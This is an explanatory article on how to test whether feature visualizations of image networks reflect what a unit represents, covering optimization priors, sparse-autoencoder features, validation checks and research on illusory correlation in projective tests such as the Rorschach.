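# How to check that feature visualizations show what a neural network represents and not what viewers read into them

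## What is a feature visualization, and where can an interpretation of it go wrong?

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks, mostly ones that process images. A program generates a synthetic picture to make one small part of a network respond as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the picture and says what that part detects. The picture often looks like a dense collage of textures and object fragments. Researchers use these pictures because a person can learn almost nothing from reading a network's millions of numerical weights.

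An image network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before it (or the pixels, for the first layer) by weights learned in training, adds up the results and passes the totals on, typically after replacing negative ones with zero. In a convolutional network, one small set of weights slides across the image and computes an output at every position. The resulting grid of outputs is called a channel. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses "unit" for one such channel, or for a single neuron in a layer that has no grid.

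A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. A channel outputs a grid of numbers, so researchers have to choose how to reduce the grid to one number, and they commonly take the average. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead combine 30% of the grid's maximum with 70% of its average positive response, partly because this suppresses repetitive textures in the final picture.

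### Making the image

The search itself goes by the name activation maximization. The program begins with random noise and runs it through the network to get the unit's activation. Next it computes the gradient, which states for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. One backward pass through the network yields all of these figures at once. The program then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the whole cycle. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write a single step as

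x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation, ∂f(x)/∂x is the gradient, and η sets the size of the step. They take 1,000 such steps per picture. Training a network uses nearly the same arithmetic, except that training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. In an example from Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, the noise gives way first to circular shapes and then to objects with the characteristic texture of a golf ball.

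In this bare form the procedure mostly fails. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that it produces noise and fine, nonsensical patterns to which the network nevertheless responds strongly. Practitioners therefore subtract a penalty for images that look wrong in some specified way. The usual objective, as it appears for example in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022), is

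x* = argmax f(x) − λR(x)

"Argmax" means the x for which the expression after it is largest, so x* is the winning image. R(x) is the penalty, which might for instance grow with every abrupt jump between neighbouring pixels. The number λ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. At λ = 0 only the activation counts, and at a large λ the program will give up a good deal of activation to get a smoother picture. (In practice the program climbs whichever hill it starts on, so x* is a local peak, and a different patch of starting noise can lead to a different picture.)

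Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced and named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, and they held the overall magnitude of the pixel values fixed instead of subtracting a penalty. They started the search from nine different patches of noise and, to their surprise, usually got roughly the same pattern. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the results no longer agreed, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier data were so simple.

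Four years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They penalized the sum of the squared pixel values and visualized the output scores for whole classes, such as a breed of dog. The 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert focused on the channels in the middle of a network. It combined several ways of suppressing noise and came with a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

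The other common way to study a unit uses real images instead of synthesized ones. A researcher runs a large collection of them through the network, ranks them by the unit's activation, and looks at the top few, which are called the unit's natural exemplars. These are easy to interpret, and images further down the ranking show what activates the unit moderately or hardly at all.

Photographs that strongly activate a unit can be hard to interpret because they contain many things at once. If every such photograph shows a dog on a lawn, the photographs alone cannot show whether the unit responds to the dog or the lawn. Optimization can help because the program adds to the image only what raises the activation (or lowers the penalty). Looking at where in the photograph the unit is most active does not reliably identify the cause. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*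 (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them, and found that the most active patch often only appears alongside the real cause of the activation. One feature that appeared to be about an open mouth also required eyes and a nose.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues for using synthetic images and natural exemplars together. The synthetic image shows something that causes the unit to fire, and the natural exemplars show whether the same thing makes it fire in practice and whether anything else does.

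### From the image to a claim

A researcher runs activation maximization for a couple of thousand steps on a hypothetical unit, channel 88 in a middle layer of a photograph classifier. The resulting picture has pairs of dark round spots, a darker blob below each pair, and fine brown lines throughout. The researcher writes, "Channel 88 detects dog faces."

That sentence goes far beyond the picture. It depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail separately: that the picture reflects the unit, that the picture really shows dog faces, and that whatever produces the unit's strongest response also accounts for its ordinary ones.

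The method may have shaped the image, because the program maximized the activation minus λR(x), so the penalty affected the pixels along with the unit. Zhou and colleagues point out that x* also maximizes the product exp(f(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor works like a prior belief about what images look like, and it is the same for every unit in the network. If R(x) penalizes fine detail, for example, fur might come out as smooth rounded lumps, which already look somewhat like snouts. *I know it when I see it* (2017) therefore treats the penalty as an interpretation that someone has made before any viewer sees the image.

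Other refinements carry the same risk. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sometimes optimized several pictures of one unit together and rewarded differences between them. They warn that this pressure can make unrelated things appear, such as eyes, so eyes in one of these pictures may not mean that the unit detects faces.

A second possibility is that the picture accurately shows what activates channel 88, but the viewer reads the dog into it. Most people see a face in two dark spots above a third. An interpretation that comes from the viewer's own expectations is a projection.

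Viewers can't easily rule out projection by looking more closely at the images. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualized a feature inside an image generator and got strokes running from top left to bottom right. The feature's natural exemplars had no object or texture in common, but the researchers saw that these images shared a diagonal composition, and noted that the exemplars alone would not clearly have revealed it. This may well be a real discovery that only the synthetic image made possible. But a person who has just looked at diagonal strokes will also find diagonals in many paintings, and comparing the images side by side cannot show which explanation is right.

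Expectations can also enter before the reader sees anything, through the choice of which picture to print. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to a model that predicts human brain activity from the internal activations of a video network. For the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds preferentially to faces, they ran the search from five starting points and report facial features in every result. In their main figure they then replaced one of the five with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced, although it did not have the highest activation. They disclose this and recommend choosing representative pictures by inspection. That is a sensible way to get a legible figure. It is a poor way to test whether the model's face area prefers faces, since the images have to look like faces to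 be selected. (They were stricter elsewhere. For a region that responds to scenes and buildings they got parallel lines, and declined to see architecture in them.)

Finally, a claim based on an accurate, correctly read picture may still be wrong about most of what the unit does, because x* is an extreme case by construction. One channel that Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimized reached an activation of 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. The best face image that Bladon and Bent obtained activated the predicted face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did, though they compared it with only one photograph.

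An extreme case can be unlike all the ordinary ones. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see that sequence, and the ones people do see contain about 600 heads. Zhou and colleagues make the same argument about images, saying that in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, the highest point can be very far from anything typical.

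They also generated images for one feature of the vision model DINOv3 at increasing levels of activation. At lower levels, the images showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often with no ball or only a faint one. At higher levels, every image contained a prominent tennis ball, and the surroundings varied. The label "detects tennis balls" would therefore be fair at the top of that range but misleading at the bottom. This one example doesn't show how common such shifts are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models, where different parts of a single neuron's activation range tend to correspond to different concepts.

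Something similar to the channel 88 example happened with a real unit, number 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. The simple optimized image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that a viewer might think the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated a more varied set of images, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The natural exemplars were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

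Replacing synthetic images with real photographs removes only the worry about the penalty. The top nine photographs are still the ones that produce the strongest responses, and a viewer can read a meaning into them as easily as into one synthetic image.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

In the example so far, channel 88 has one correct description, which the researcher might miss. Some units have no single correct description because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. The standard example is a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that cats and cars share and concluded that there isn't one, because the optimized images show whiskers and eyes in some places and shiny car bodywork in others. They attribute this to superposition, in which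 a network with more features to represent than units spreads each feature over many units, so each unit carries parts of several features.

A polysemantic unit differs from one that responds to a single idea in several forms, such as footballs and tennis balls. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) handled varied forms by starting the search from different kinds of real image, so that each start would lead to a different facet. The danger is worse for polysemantic units, because a single run on a unit that responds to cats and cars may show only the cats. The interpretation "detects cat faces" would then be true and well supported by the picture, but badly incomplete. Natural exemplars offer some protection. *DUNE* (2026) relies on the fact that if a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, all three should appear among the image regions that activate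 it most, provided the researcher collects enough of them.

For this reason, much of the work from 2025 and 2026 visualizes sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of a layer in the original network as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a fixed weighted combination of the layer's units, and researchers hope that it stands for one thing. Activation maximization works on a direction just as it works on a channel.

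*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses it this way on a network trained on images of patients' neurons. Szokalski and Modrzejewski do the same with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. One raw channel produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, while some of the dictionary features produced recognizable roses, cables or human figures. Zhu and Cangelosi also applied the method to a vision transformer, treating each position in the network's internal vectors as if it were a channel. Their pictures were more diffuse than those from convolutional networks.

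Zhou and colleagues generated four images each for 100 randomly chosen neurons and 100 randomly chosen dictionary features of DINOv3, and had the language model GPT-5.4 rate from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a shared concept. It gave a 3 or 4 to 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features. These ratings don't settle how much the dictionary helps, because they only measure whether a concept is visible in the images. Four images can clearly show a concept that isn't what the unit responds to in everyday photographs.

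Two terms from psychological testing keep these matters apart. Reliability is how far independent judges agree on an interpretation beyond what chance would produce. Validity is how far the interpretation is true of the unit, and judges can agree completely on one that is false. (The literature is not consistent about the words. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method "unreliable" if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images, which in these terms is a problem of validity.)

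## How much of the picture comes from the method and not from the network?

Unconstrained activation maximization usually produces noise resembling television static, so every legible feature visualization is partly a product of whatever the researcher did to remove the noise. The technique used determines how much of the picture it contributes, and which parts.

### Why the raw result is noise

Part of the cause is the way networks shrink images. Many convolutional layers move their filters two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel in a row falls under two filter positions, and the pixels in between fall under one. The gradient at a pixel sums the contributions from every position that covers it, so it tends to be larger on a regular grid, and each optimization step adds a little of that grid to the image. Pooling layers, which reduce each small block of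 numbers to one, have a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* gives this as an important part of the explanation and notes that the cause is not fully understood.

The rest of the noise is probably related to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the program shifts each number very slightly in the direction that raises the activation, the effects can add up to a large rise without forming any shape. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that networks trained to resist such changes produce less of this noise, so at least some of it comes from the network.

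They also measured the problem. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients across the whole frame (low frequencies) to variation from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). They used the techniques of 2017 to generate ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes from a vision transformer. These pictures contained far more high-frequency energy than the average photograph in ImageNet, the labelled collection on which many of these networks train. They saw no such excess in pictures from older networks such as VGG. The remedies that made GoogLeNet's pictures legible work much less well on newer networks, and researchers have kept proposing stronger ones.

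### What a viewer may see that the constraint supplied

The usual frequency penalty is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ ( |x[i+1, j] − x[i, j]| + |x[i, j+1] − x[i, j]| )

If the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels, a row of 100 pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has a penalty of 99. A row with one clean edge has a penalty of 1, and so does a gradual ramp from black to white. Some versions square the differences first, which leaves the penalty for the edge at 1 but lowers it to about 0.01 for the ramp, and so pushes the search towards soft shading. Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect.

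Either way, the viewer gets smooth, rounded forms whatever the unit, so the absence of a fine texture such as wire mesh is not evidence about the unit. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas and leaves strong edges alone, reduces this problem, but crisp outlines may then come from the filter rather than the network.

With random movement, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step, so only patterns that activate the unit in all these positions keep growing. One-pixel stripes don't survive, because a shift of one pixel swaps black and white. *Feature Visualization* used a shift of up to 16 pixels, a rescaling of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and another shift of up to 8 pixels at each of 2,560 steps.

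Thick lines survive this treatment better than thin ones. Repeated motifs probably also survive well, because after a shift another copy lies roughly where the first one was. Averaging over a channel's grid also favors repetition, since ten dog noses score higher than one. An image full of noses is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds specifically to groups.

In the same article, the program adjusts the strengths of waves instead of individual pixels, after rescaling the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. It is unclear whether this counts as a prior. It might only speed up the optimization, since the pictures keep improving for as long as the program runs. But it also seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other constraint is off. The program adjusts colours in a similar way, based on how red, green and blue vary together in the training photographs, so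 a natural-looking palette may come from that calculation.

Learned image generators add much more to the picture. A generator G is a second network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. The program searches for the z that maximizes f(G(z)) instead of adjusting pixels directly, so it can only find images that G can produce. Suppose a unit responds only to fur. If the generator was trained on photographs of animals, which rarely show fur by itself, it will probably produce a whole dog, with eyes, a lawn and plausible lighting. The viewer can't tell from this picture that the unit needed only the fur.

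### Fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues wanted legible pictures of large networks without a generator. Each wave in an image has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie), and people recognize objects mostly from the phases. In their method, magnitude-constrained optimization or MACO, the program sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

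φ* = argmax E[ f( τ( F⁻¹( r · e^(iφ) ) ) ) ]

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, τ is a random crop plus a little random noise, and E averages over these random crops and noise. There is no penalty term, so nobody has to choose λ.

The fixed magnitudes still affect the picture, because they give every unit's picture the same amount of contrast at each scale. No choice of phases can produce a plain blue sky, so if a unit responds to plain sky, its picture will show texture instead. The search optimizes the unit's response to random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average, and this may well encourage copies of one motif all over the frame. Fel and colleagues also fade out the regions where the gradients were weakest during the search. This hides some of the filler texture, but it can give the remaining shape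 an outline that the search didn't produce.

MACO clearly beat the 2017 techniques on its developers' measures. They showed the pictures to six other classifiers. For pictures made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, one of the six recognized the intended class in 96% of the MACO pictures and 52% of the older ones. They caution that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well, and that exposing a spurious feature may require a picture whose spectrum no photograph has.

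A MACO picture can lose what a network's decision depended on, even though the magnitudes in its spectrum come from real photographs. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) took the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a photograph, generated a MACO picture to activate all six, and checked whether the classifier gave the picture the same label as the photograph. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, did so 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time. Optimizing six sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons raised the transformer's rate to 99% but lowered ResNet-50's to 83%.

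### The dilemma

Nobody can interpret an image made with a weak prior, but if the prior is strong, the part that people interpret may come from the prior. Offert and Bell (2020), writing from visual studies as well as computer science, make a general criticism of this kind. They argue that the raw optimized image may be the closest available picture of what a neuron has learned, but that a person can't read anything in it. Researchers have to add constraints to make it show something recognizable, and in Offert and Bell's view each constraint moves the image further from what the network has learned.

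Offert and Bell identify two things that visualization methods add to the picture. Penalties and random movement give it a natural mix of frequencies, and learned generators also give it separate, coherent objects. But convolutional networks spread each object over many shared units, so a picture of one coherent object suggests an organization that the network lacks. In both cases, they argue, the readable picture no longer reflects how the network represents the visual world. They conclude that the more legible a visualization is, the less it represents the network, and that people should treat these pictures as illustrations rather than as traces of the network in the way a photograph is a trace of its subject.

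Their own experiment is more encouraging than the theory. They visualized class outputs of InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, and picked out pictures that looked odd. The one for "sunglasses" contained landscapes mirrored in the lenses, which they took to be deserts. They then looked through the training photographs and found many close-ups of sunglasses with scenery reflected in them. The picture had shown them something true about the dataset, the reflections, but they had read the desert into it, and they needed the photographs to tell the two apart.

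The standard defence of priors is older than this criticism. *Feature Visualization* describes the high-frequency patterns as a kind of cheating, ways of activating a neuron "that don't occur in real life". If that is right, a prior that suppresses these patterns removes only inputs the network will never receive in use.

Whether static should be suppressed depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. Suppressing it seems fair if the claim is that a unit responds to fur in photographs, because static is irrelevant to that. But if the claim is about what could activate the unit at all, which matters when someone may tamper with the images, the static is part of the answer. Offert and Bell also discuss the idea that adversarial patterns are features of the data that networks really use. If that is right, the case for suppressing static looks weaker, because photographs contain fine detail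 too, and a penalty on high frequencies cannot separate useful detail from static.

Even for photographs, the defence justifies ruling out static but not a generator's choice of a whole dog over a patch of fur, since both occur in real life. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the network doesn't process these pictures as it would photographs, even when they look natural.

But the criticism also overreaches, because legibility and closeness to the network don't trade off at a fixed rate. Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one at a time on FlexiViT. With the fading switched off, the pictures reached an average class score of 5.05. Without the crops and the noise they reached 11.7, and their distance from real photographs of the class, measured in the network's internal activations, grew from 618 to 707. That is the expected trade-off. The 2017 techniques with all their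 random movements, however, reached a score of only 3.22 at a distance of 673, which is worse than MACO on both counts. A badly chosen prior can cost activation and legibility together, so a better one can recover some of each. (Activation is only a rough stand-in for faithfulness, but a picture that barely activates a unit is a poor guide to it.)

### Copying the statistics of real images

Since 2025, some researchers have generated visualizations without maximizing activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from 50 reference images. For a class output, these are random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 image patches, each from a different photograph, that activate the unit most. The program then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the reference images.

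The matching compares sorted values. Suppose a channel has four positions. Sorted from largest to smallest, its values average 9, 2, 0 and 0 across the references. A typical activation-maximization picture might give 9, 9, 9 and 8, because it repeats the motif everywhere. The program compares the two lists rank by rank, squares the differences and uses gradient descent to reduce them. This leaves the first 9 unchanged and lowers the other three values, so repetition goes away unless the references also contain it.

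For inner units, the program multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the target unit. Without this step, the picture of an ear detector would include grass that happens to surround most of the ears in the reference images.

Görgün and colleagues tested pictures of ImageNet classes made from ResNet-50 by measuring how often ResNet-50 and CLIP each assigned the intended class. CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, was not used to make the pictures. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of pictures is from real photographs in a network's feature space. A lower FID means the pictures are closer to real photographs.

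| Pictures | ResNet-50 correct | CLIP correct | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| 2017 techniques | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that combines the class score with feature statistics. In the CLIP column, VITAL's pictures are nearly as recognizable as photographs.

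We should expect the pictures to be recognizable, because the program copied the statistics of 50 photographs of the class. In the standard setting for classes, the objective doesn't include the class score, so the search never tries to raise it. The score isn't used to select anything either. The picture therefore shows what the network's layers retain from photographs with a certain label, not what the output responds to.

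Two of the paper's experiments support this. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance scores to the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, only the cap and the colour associated with its spores remained. The rest of the mushroom had come from the references. They describe the choice between the two versions as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness. They also contaminated the reference sets with 5, 10 and 20 images from outside the class. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while ResNet-50's stayed above 99.8%. The network's classifications hardly changed even though the visible content changed a good deal, so a correct classification is not evidence that the visible content came from the network.

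Their comparison of 90 inner neurons may be the most useful result, because it compares each picture's activation with that of the 50 natural images that activate the neuron most. On a scale where zero means no difference, VITAL's pictures scored 0.16, those from the 2017 techniques scored −0.81, and MACO's scored −0.97. Although the sole purpose of the last two methods is to maximize activation, their pictures activated these neurons less than the natural images did.

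In a study with 58 participants, people also rated VITAL's pictures higher than MACO's for resembling the reference images. This result is partly circular, because VITAL had optimized its pictures for that resemblance. In a harder task, participants named what a class picture showed without any hint, and the median score for closeness to the true label was more than 0.2 higher with VITAL than with the other methods. In a second study, 42 people predicted which of two partly covered images activated an inner neuron more. They were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 techniques.

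### Sampling instead of climbing

Zhou and colleagues start from the objection that a maximum is untypical, and replace the single best image with a whole distribution of images. They look for the distribution that stays as close as possible to that of natural images while reaching a required average activation. "Close" means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. The solution has a simple form:

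q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation on x, and β sets how strongly that activation affects which images are sampled. Setting β = 1 multiplies the probability of an image with an activation of 2 by e², or about 7.4, relative to an image with an activation of 0. At β = 0, the activation has no effect and the samples are ordinary images.

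There is no known formula for p(x) for photographs, so the method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates what the finished image will look like, computes which change would raise the unit's activation on that estimate, and shifts the process slightly in that direction.

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random dictionary features of DINOv3, after tuning each method to reach a similar activation. This is good practice, because a method can otherwise produce natural-looking images that barely activate the feature. Average activations were 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts. Four people and two language models, who didn't know which method had made which images, rated from 1 to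 4 how clearly each set of four images shared a concept. The human average was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The raters' verbal descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS. EnergyDPS led clearly on one automatic measure of image quality (0.58 against 0.42 for MACO) but only marginally on another (6.78 against 6.75 for DiffExplainer).

These scores can't resolve the old objection that a learned prior will inevitably do well on measures of naturalness. Fel and colleagues left learned generators out of their own comparison for this reason. Zhou and colleagues reply that natural images are the right reference for a model of natural images, but they concede that their prior may favour natural-looking content and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

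Another drawback is that if balls activate a unit and most photographs of balls also contain a court, raising the probability of balls raises the probability of courts. The ball and the court are then as hard to separate as they are in natural exemplars. *Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum from unconstrained optimization to dataset images, which carry the greatest risk of misleading correlations. EnergyDPS and VITAL are close to the dataset end. They are good at showing what usually appears with a feature in photographs, but weaker at showing which part of the scene is needed to activate the unit.

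### Checks across priors and random starts

Since no prior is neutral, a researcher can vary it and see which features remain. Suppose that for channel 88, the hypothetical dog-face unit, the researcher makes ten pictures with a total-variation penalty, ten with random movements alone and ten with MACO. Fine brown lines appear in all 30, pairs of dark spots in 17, and snout-like lumps only under the total-variation penalty. The researcher should leave the lumps out of the unit's description, because the penalty produces lumps anyway. The lines stay in the description, and the spots are at best a facet of what the unit responds to. The revised description is "responds to something like fur, sometimes with eyes" instead of "detects dog faces".

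The priors in such a test should have different weaknesses. Total variation and blurring both remove fine texture, so agreement between them is weak evidence. A mesh pattern that vanishes under blurring may still be what the unit responds to, so the researcher should also look for it under a prior that permits fine detail.

With a generator or a diffusion model, the researcher can run a more direct control by generating a second batch from the same starting noise at β = 0, where the unit has no influence, and comparing the two batches. This control follows from the formula for q(x), although Zhou and colleagues don't propose it as a test. If half of the images made at β = 0 contain eyes, then eyes in half of the guided images are no evidence that the unit represents eyes.

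Varying the random start addresses a different weakness, which is that the search tends to stop at the nearest peak. Ten starts under one prior still share that prior, so they can't replace the first check. They do show how much of a single picture depended on its random start, provided the researcher fixes the number of starts in advance and shows all the results. Starting from photographs widens the range further. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that changes a real image to activate the unit more while keeping the image recognizable. If the method adds fur to a dog, a car and a bowl of fruit, that is better evidence that the unit responds to fur than if fur appears only on the dog, where the starting image may have supplied it.

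Finally, researchers should print each picture's activation beside it, along with the activations of the top natural exemplars and of ordinary images. They should compute all of these the same way, on whole images without random crops, because an average over a channel's grid and a maximum over it can rank pictures differently. If the synthetic picture's activation is below those of the exemplars, as was probably true of most MACO pictures in Görgün and colleagues' comparison, the search failed to find a strong stimulus, and the photographs are the better guide. If it is far above them, the picture shows an extreme that may never occur in the network's inputs. A picture in the same range as the exemplars avoids both problems, but it is useful only if it shows something the photographs don't, and *Natural images are more informative for interpreting cnn activations* (2020) reports that people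 learned more from the photographs.

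## What did research on projective tests find about interpreting ambiguous images?

Varying the prior and the random start doesn't stop viewers from reading a dog into an accurate picture of fur. Clinical psychologists had much the same problem decades earlier when they judged people's personalities from inkblots and drawings, and other psychologists then tested those judgments in controlled experiments.

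### The tests

The Rorschach test dates from the 1920s and consists of ten symmetrical inkblots, five in black and white and five with colour. A psychologist hands the client one blot at a time and asks what it looks like. The psychologist then scores each answer for its content (for example, an animal or food), the part of the blot the client used, and what suggested the answer, such as colour, shading or an impression of movement. There are more than 100 possible scores, and scoring and interpretation take up to two hours.

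The Draw-a-Person test, which Karen Machover published in 1949, is simpler. The client draws a person on a blank sheet, then usually a second person of the opposite sex. The psychologist looks for telling features, such as a large head or broad shoulders.

Both are projective tests. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000), in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, explain that people draw on their own needs and experiences to make sense of something ambiguous, so a psychologist can supposedly work backwards from the answer to the personality. They regard the first step as relatively uncontroversial. Working backwards is the problem, because the client's drawing is ambiguous too, and the psychologist also has expectations. Chapman and Chapman (1982), in *Test results are what you think they are*, suggested that these tests may be projective "in more ways than one".

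### Links that were not in the data

By the 1960s, much evidence had accumulated against the Draw-a-Person test. Schaeffer (1964), in *Clinical psychologists' ability to use the Draw-A-Person test*, noted that studies had typically failed to support specific hypotheses about the drawings. Clinicians still used the test, and Loren and Jean Chapman tried to explain why.

*Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes the experiment, which the Chapmans published in 1967. The Chapmans first asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing go with which symptoms and traits. The clinicians strongly agreed with each other. For example, 91% said atypical eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said a large or emphasized head indicates intelligence. The manuals for the test contained the same links, but many earlier studies had disconfirmed them.

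The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms that the clinicians had linked to drawings. The Chapmans assigned the statements at random, so men who drew odd eyes were no more likely than others to be described as suspicious. After seeing all the drawings, the students had to say which features the men with each symptom had tended to draw.

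The students reported the same links as the clinicians. They said that suspicious men drew atypical eyes and that men who worried about their manliness drew broad shoulders. No one had taught them these links, and the material they were shown didn't contain them. The Chapmans suspected that many of the clinicians' beliefs had started the same way. This is an inference, since a clinician could have learned the links from a manual. But the manual's author could have formed the beliefs this way too, because the students' reports show that a person can arrive at the same links without any supporting cases.

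Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. Loren Chapman defined it as an observer's report of a correlation between two kinds of event that are uncorrelated, less correlated than reported, or correlated in the opposite direction.

The effect was no smaller when students had more time with the drawings, which they had first seen for only 30 seconds each. King and Koehler (2000) describe the Chapmans' follow-ups in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*. In one, students went through the drawings once a day for three days, and in another they could look at each drawing for as long as they liked.

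In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the study with the Rorschach. They chose homosexuality, which the American psychiatric manual then listed as a diagnosis and which clinicians claimed to detect from the inkblots. The great majority of the clinicians named the same few signs, such as seeing feminine clothing, genitals or a figure of uncertain sex. Students who read Rorschach answers paired with personality statements also picked out these signs, although the pairs were arranged so that the true correlation was zero. According to the encyclopedia article *Rorschach test*, the Chapmans also prepared a set in which the signs never came from homosexual men, and the students still saw a strong positive link.

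In a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham, training did not stop people from reporting links that were not there. The study used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire scored on ten named scales, such as "Depression". Dowling and Graham paired scale names with ten statements about behaviour, for instance that a person sleeps whenever possible or keeps his clothes neat, and arranged the pairs so that no statement went with one scale more than with another. Undergraduates, who had seen the names of the scales but no descriptions, reported a link for six of the ten statements. Graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI reported a link for nine.

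The graduate students' training may well have been the cause, because someone who knows what a scale is supposed to measure associates more things with its name. The comparison is limited, because it counts links without measuring how strongly people believed in them, and students fresh from a course are not experienced clinicians. Still, it shows that knowing the field doesn't automatically protect people from the effect. Since the materials contained no pictures, it also shows that the effect doesn't depend on anything peculiar to looking at images.

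### Where the links come from

To tell whether two things tend to occur together, a person needs four numbers: how often both occur, how often each occurs without the other, and how often neither occurs. Watts and colleagues report that people rely mainly on how often both occur. Those cases are memorable and fit what people expect, and cases where neither occurs leave little to remember.

The usual way of looking at a unit makes this worse. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs, looks at the 50 that activate the hypothetical channel 88 most, and sees grass in 40 of them. The full counts might be these:

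| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 40 | 10 |
| Weaker response | 760 | 190 |

Grass appears in 80% of the photographs in both rows, so it has nothing to do with the unit. A display of natural exemplars shows only the top row, so even a careful researcher who looks at nothing else can't make this comparison.

Neglecting three of the four numbers would explain why people see too many links, but not why different people see the same ones. King and Koehler attributed this agreement to the meanings of words. They used handwriting, which graphologists claim reveals personality. (The evidence for graphology is poor. A generous estimate of its accuracy with neutral texts is a correlation of .12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) In their first experiment, 78 students spent 15 minutes with a book of 40 handwritten copies of the same cooking recipe, each paired at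 random with an invented personality profile. King and Koehler warned the students that some or all of the handwriting features might predict nothing.

The students then judged 84 pairings of a handwriting feature with a personality dimension. A separate group of 80, who didn't know the study was about handwriting, rated how close the paired words were in meaning, such as "fast" and "impulsive". The small chance correlations in the book explained at most 2% of the differences between the average judgments, and closeness in meaning explained roughly another 40%. On average, the students reported seeing all six of the links that King and Koehler had singled out as ones graphologists believe in.

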